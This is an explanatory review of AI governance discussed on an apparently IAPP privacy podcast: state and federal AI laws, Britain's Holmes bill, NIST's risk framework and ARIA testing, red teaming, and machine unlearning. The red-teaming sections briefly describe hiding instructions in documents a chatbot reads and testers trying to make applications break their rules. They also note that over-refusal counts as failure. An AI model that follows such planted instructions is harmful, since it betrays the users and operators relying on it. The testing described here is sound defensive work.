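Law firms disagree about the last column. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of Holland & Knight, find that the employment rules require disclosure but not risk assessments. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) says companies must do risk assessments. The first reading is more specific, and it fits the governor's account, which mentions only notice to workers.

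The act is broader than SB 2 in other ways. Chatbot operators must try to detect signs of suicidal thinking and respond with suitable resources. Providers may not offer sexually explicit chatbots to minors. Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026) also lists duties for developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and rules on tracing AI-generated content.

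Maroney got a law, but its hiring provisions lack the testing that his argument about trust relied on. Bracy's interview with Solove covered why "notice and choice", the practice of telling people what happens to their data and letting them decide, has failed consumers. Solove argued in his 2013 article *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that people can't realistically assess the many organisations that use their data. Job applicants are in an even weaker position, because a notice that software will rank them is little help if their only alternative is not to apply.

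### Regulating AI through privacy law

Connecticut passed some of what Maroney lost in SB 2 as part of a 2025 privacy law. The law lets people opt out of certain automated decisions on matters such as jobs, insurance and health care, and question the results. It also requires collectors of sensitive data to tell people if they use it to train large language models.

California has gone further. Tom Kemp, who came on the podcast in February 2026, runs the California Privacy Protection Agency, the first US regulator devoted to privacy. The agency's new regulations, which took effect that January, require risk assessments for some uses of personal data. From 2027, businesses that let technology replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions such as hiring or lending must also give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let people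 opt out. As in SB 2, a company can avoid the duties on automated decisions by giving a person real control over the outcome. The notes for Kemp's episode list these rules among his agency's tasks but don't explain how he planned to enforce them.

This approach has been easier politically because the legislature or a regulator can build on an existing privacy statute. It also gives much of the work to the privacy officers who make up Bracy's audience.

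### Can Washington override the states?

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. No such law exists for AI, but in 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Maroney objected that the ban would stop states from protecting children online and fighting deepfake pornography, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump's Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025). The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

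Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal rules would override conflicting parts of state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

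Courts haven't settled the question. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with one based mainly on notice, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, though a Colorado task force had been reworking the law since at least February 2025. Connecticut passed its act despite the order. Governor Ned Lamont had worried about a patchwork a year earlier, but in his office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), he argued that states had to act because the federal government had not. He was speaking mainly about children and social media.

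Congress is now considering narrower forms of pre-emption. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set national rules for developers of the most advanced models and bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Her party takes control of the House in January 2027.

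Connecticut's hiring and chatbot rules would probably survive the July bill, which keeps state rules for deployers and protections for minors. Connecticut's duties for frontier developers are at greater risk of being preempted. Trahan's version would preserve them if they were stricter than the federal rules, but someone would have to decide which law was stricter.

Tene returned to Bracy's show in January 2026 to discuss the year ahead, including state AI legislation. The published notes list his topics but include no predictions.

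In March 2026, Bracy interviewed Bill Guidera, a deputy assistant secretary at the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports. On *Scaling Laws*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, had summed up Trump's approach as "more American AI". Guidera's agency helps sell that AI abroad through an export programme that Trump ordered in July 2025. Guidera and Bracy mostly discussed the agreements that let companies move personal data between countries. AI exporters need these agreements too, because a German hospital can't easily use an American AI service if it isn't allowed to send patient data to the United States.

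### Lord Holmes and a British AI authority

Britain's Conservative government also wanted to avoid a general AI law. In 2023 it chose to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and medicines. They were to follow five principles that had no statutory force: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision.

Holmes, a Conservative peer, thought this left gaps. In November 2023 he introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill as a private member's bill, which is one without government sponsorship. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators, look for gaps between their powers and accredit independent AI auditors. It would also have put into law principles much like the government's own. Businesses that develop or use AI would have had to appoint an AI officer, and anyone training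 a model would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used.

The bill is much lighter than the AI Act. It has no list of high-risk uses and leaves most of the detail to ministers. That makes it easier to adapt, but a company could not have learned from it what its AI officer would have to do in practice.

Bracy interviewed Holmes around the bill's second reading, its first full debate, on 22 March 2024. The Lords passed it that May and sent it to the House of Commons, where it lapsed within weeks because the prime minister called a general election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. Labour, by then in government, had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025.

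## How did guests say organisations should assess and manage AI risk?

An organisation that appoints someone to oversee AI, as Lord Holmes's bill would have required, still has to decide what that person should do. Bracy discussed such practical questions with a government scientist, a practising lawyer, an engineer, a law professor and an IAPP colleague. Most of their published advice is in their own articles, reports and other interviews.

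### NIST's framework

Reva Schwartz, then a research scientist at NIST, first appeared on the podcast in February 2023, a month after the agency released its AI Risk Management Framework. Congress had told NIST to write voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, according to the IAPP's *NIST's Reva Schwartz on the new AI Risk Management Framework*. Schwartz was the chief architect of the framework's companion playbook of suggested actions.

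The framework divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** leaders assign responsibility, set policies and decide how much risk they will accept.
- **Map:** staff describe the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect.
- **Measure:** they test for the risks they have found and track them over time.
- **Manage:** they decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and keep watching.

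For example, a retailer might want software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. Under Govern, it puts the head of recruitment in charge, with authority to stop the project. Under Map, her team records that the software will decide who gets an interview and that its developer trained it on past hires, who were mostly men. Under Measure, the team runs the software on old applications. The software selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%), so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment practice, anything below 80% is a warning sign. Under Manage, the team discovers that the software marks people down for career breaks, has the developer remove that factor, and repeats the test.

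If the gap remains, the retailer can drop the software. Akin Gump's *New AI Guidance* says that, under the framework, organisations should replace or switch off systems whose results don't match their intended purpose.

But NIST doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. The retailer could go through all four functions, decide that 70% was good enough and start using the software. This flexibility lets a hospital and a bank use the same framework, but any minimum standard has to come from elsewhere, such as discrimination law or the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

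### Testing AI with people

Schwartz returned in August 2024 to discuss Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST research programme that she led. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, but a model's test score measures neither. ARIA addressed this difficulty with the Measure function.

NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* compares chatbots with loans. A lender can use records of past defaults to estimate how likely a borrower is to default and how much money it would lose. A chatbot's developer may know that the model invents facts in 1.5% of test answers, but can't work out from that figure how often users will see a false answer, whether they will notice, or what will happen if they act on it.

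ARIA therefore tests each application at three levels. In model testing, NIST sends it a fixed set of prompts to check what it can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday task and then fill in a questionnaire. Schwartz said in AFCEA's autumn 2024 *On Point* interview that following one application through all three levels could show how its capabilities lead to risks and then to effects on people.

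The pilot used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. One chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect people's diets without stereotyping them, and a travel planner had to avoid inventing facts. The red team's instructions suggested trying to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. An application also broke the rules if it withheld permitted information, so a chatbot couldn't pass by refusing every question.

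In the pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) write that five organisations submitted seven applications. The table shows example scores that NIST (2025) published in the report. Higher scores mean more risk, and the maximum is 10.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
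| B: television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score in each example is the worst of the three. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because their tasks differ, but the scores within each row support Schwartz's argument. Application B did worst with ordinary users, and a developer who ran only the automated test would have missed this. Application C did worst in the automated test and best with ordinary users.

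This is weak evidence, though. The pilot was small, and the automated test for the television task had only three prompts. The scores also depend on human judgement. Before NIST calibrated their judgements, annotators couldn't tell in 111 of 741 cases whether an application had broken a rule. Nobody has shown that a chatbot that keeps a plot twist secret will also protect medical records.

NIST had planned a first full evaluation for spring 2025, but the report it published that November still covered only the pilot. In August 2026 it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests. In September it published a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations. Companies can borrow these methods, but they can't use an ARIA score as proof of compliance. Schwartz told AFCEA that the programme was not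 meant for oversight or certification.

In the interview *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), Schwartz argued that the hardest AI risks come more from how people use the tools than from what the tools can do. That is plausible for a hiring tool, whose effect depends on whether recruiters question its rankings. It is less convincing for a model that can help carry out cyberattacks, because the model's abilities limit how much damage a malicious user can do.

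### Red teaming before release

In a November 2024 interview, Brenda Leong discussed red teaming as a way for organisations to assess risk before they deploy a system. Bracy (2024) introduced red teaming in *AI red teaming strategy and risk assessments* as a technique borrowed from security. Leong now runs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, whose work includes red teaming generative AI and auditing models, according to the IAPP's *Brenda Leong, AIGP, CIPP/US*.

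Suppose a pharmacy wants to test a chatbot that answers customers' questions. A security specialist might hide an instruction in a document the chatbot reads, to see whether it follows it. A pharmacist would recognise a dangerous dose that the specialist might overlook, and a lawyer would know which false promises could make the pharmacy liable. In the United States, having lawyers run the test may also let a company keep the findings confidential under legal privilege. That can encourage testers to be frank, but it also keeps evidence from customers and regulators.

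The team can't test everything, so it has to choose which harms to look for. It can start from who will use the chatbot and what for, then rank the possible harms by how serious and likely they are. Each harm then needs a rule precise enough for two people to agree on whether the chatbot broke it. For example, a tester can check "Never recommend more than the maximum dose on the label", whereas "Give safe advice" is too vague.

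NIST's questionnaires for the ARIA pilot are a useful model for what to record. Red teamers reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked, how much effort they needed and whether a failure was obvious when it happened. They also described their strategy and any harmful results outside the assigned task. A company should also record the full conversations and the system version so it can repeat a successful attack after a repair.

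Passing a test is only limited evidence that a system is safe. If 300 test attacks all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a chatbot facing 100,000 attacks a month could still fail up to about 1,000 times. The estimate also holds only if real attackers behave like the testers, but real attackers can study the system and adapt. It applies only to the version tested, so a new model or data source can make the result obsolete.

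In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas combine red teaming with field tests in the setting where people will use the system. This helps with failures nobody causes deliberately, such as a customer misreading a correct answer.

Leong returned with Andrew Burt in November 2025, in the episode that LaCasse hosted, to discuss the strategies and tools the two use to help companies keep their customers' trust.

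### Who should do the work?

Ashley Casovan talked with Bracy in September 2025 about the skills of an AI governance professional. Her employer, the IAPP, sells training and certification in the field.

Casovan's views are easier to find in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (Casovan, 2026), a column she wrote after the IAPP's 2026 summit. She drew similar advice from several sessions: know what the organisation wants to achieve with AI, bring in the right experts at the right time, and don't do "compliance for compliance sake". One panel discussed what should prompt a new review, including new data sources, reports of harm, changes in a system's performance, supplier problems and new laws. The retailer in the hiring example would have to repeat its test if the software's developer switched models.

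This suggests the main skill is coordination. Few people know employment law, statistics and computer security well enough to assess a hiring tool alone, but one person can learn whom to ask and when. It is less clear that companies need a separate profession for this. At the summit, Casovan hosted a discussion about whether financial institutions were building new processes for AI or extending their privacy, legal and risk processes. If extending them is enough, training an existing privacy officer may make more sense than hiring a specialist.

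Casovan also expects the job to change. At the summit, she heard more questions than established practices, with people asking which reviews AI agents could do better than humans and how to train the agents to do them.

### Privacy around robots

Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, spoke to Bracy in April 2025 about robots with built-in AI. Relford had helped create a privacy framework for these robots, according to the IAPP. The published notes don't describe the framework's contents, but they list the amount of data a robot's sensors collect as the main difficulty.

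A website mostly collects what its users type and click. A home robot that carries laundry needs a camera to find the stairs, and the camera may also record the medicine on a bedside table or a visitor who never agreed to be recorded. A privacy notice on the owner's phone won't reach the visitor. The designer could have the robot process the images itself and save only a map of the floor, but then the manufacturer would have no recordings to study if the robot fell down the stairs.

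### Why is it hard to delete data from a model?

Once a company has trained a model on personal data, removing the data is much harder. In March 2026, Jevan Hutson discussed techniques for doing so, known as machine unlearning. *Forget Me Not?*, a law review article Hutson had recently published with Cedric Whitney and Jay Conrad, argues that unlearning can help to enforce privacy law but can't replace limits on collecting data.

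Suppose a company publishes the average salary of ten people, €50,000, and then deletes the record of someone who earned €95,000. The published average still reflects the deleted salary until the company recalculates it from the other nine records, which gives €45,000.

A large language model is much harder to correct. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, in many small steps, each dependent on the earlier ones. No single parameter holds one person's record, and simple subtraction can't remove the record's effect.

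Exact unlearning means retraining a model without the deleted record. A company can reduce the computation this takes by dividing its data in advance. Suppose it splits a million records into ten equal parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the ten models' answers. If someone whose record is in the seventh part asks for its deletion, the company removes it and retrains only the seventh model, which takes about a tenth of the computation needed to retrain all ten.

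The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Ten requests spread at random would affect six or seven of the ten parts on average, and fifty would affect nearly all of them. Using more parts reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but each model then learns from less data and may become less accurate. The company also has to choose this design before training and track which part contains each record. Hutson and colleagues conclude that exact methods give the strongest assurance but are expensive and hard to apply to the largest models.

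Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model to weaken the data's influence. Hutson's favourite example is an experiment by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, who tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. This took about one hour on a graphics processor, compared with 184,000 hours to train the original model. The article calls their technique "Fisher scrubbing", which means adding noise to a model's parameters, but it describes fine-tuning. The researchers replaced distinctive terms from the books with neutral ones and briefly trained the model on the result. Neither technique proves that the information is gone.

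A third option is to block certain answers. This takes few resources and can prevent leaks, but the information stays in the model, and a filter that blocks someone's name has to contain that name.

Hutson told a podcast at the UW School of Law that some influence may survive even exact retraining. This can happen when other records repeat or imply the same facts, even though the retrained model has never seen the deleted record. Hutson also warned that unlearning can reveal who asked for deletion. In the salary example, anyone who sees both averages can work out the missing salary by subtracting nine times €45,000 from ten times €50,000, which gives €95,000. Attackers can compare two versions of a model in a similar way.

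### Does unlearning work?

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a critique that Hutson's article relies on, describes unlearning as imperfect and only one of many possible approaches. Much of the research in 2026 has tested one weakness, which appears when companies compress a model to run on cheaper hardware.

Compression stores each parameter less precisely. If unlearning changes a parameter from 0.52 to 0.48, rounding to the nearest tenth erases the change, because both values become 0.5. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that compression restored more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings. In *DurableUn* (2026), Khan and Sohel tested seven unlearning methods on a language model with eight billion parameters. None combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression.

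Newer methods work better after compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces one that kept most of its effect. The model's score for knowledge of the books it was supposed to forget fell from 30.9 to 25.5 after compression, but its score for news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, so some knowledge came back. In September, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reported substantially more durable forgetting from a method that accounts for compression from the start.

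These results make compression look like a fixable problem, but they also mean that a regulator should test the version people will use. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) sets out stricter checks for models that handle images as well as text. Testers compress the model, retrain it on related material to see whether the knowledge returns, and look for traces of it in the model's internal signals. Passing these checks would be much better evidence that the knowledge is gone than a chatbot's refusal to answer, but a stronger test could still find some of it.

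### What regulators could do with it

US regulators can already impose a harsher remedy by ordering a company to delete its models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built with improperly obtained photos. Hutson counts about nine such orders since 2019. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend objects that destroying a whole model can be disproportionate when only a small share of its data was unlawful.

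Hutson and colleagues propose unlearning as a compromise. A settlement could require a company to remove the data from the model if feasible and to delete the model if not, which would give companies a reason to plan for deletion. The company would have to document the process and let outsiders check the result. The settlement should also cover any models derived from the original, because the data could otherwise remain in them.

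Officials in state attorneys general's offices told Hutson that companies often call removal technically impossible. Hutson answers that methods exist, though some are more demanding than others. This is a good reply to a company that could have divided its data before training and chose not to. It is less persuasive for a large language model already trained as a single network, where exact removal still means retraining almost from scratch. Hutson acknowledged that regulators may not accept approximate removal under the GDPR.

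The authors also worry that companies will collect data carelessly if they think they can always unlearn it later. On the law school's podcast, Hutson said that even privacy lawyers can't know which companies have trained on their personal data, and might have to send a thousand deletion requests. Hutson would prefer laws that limit what companies may collect, including a narrower exemption for personal data publicly available online.
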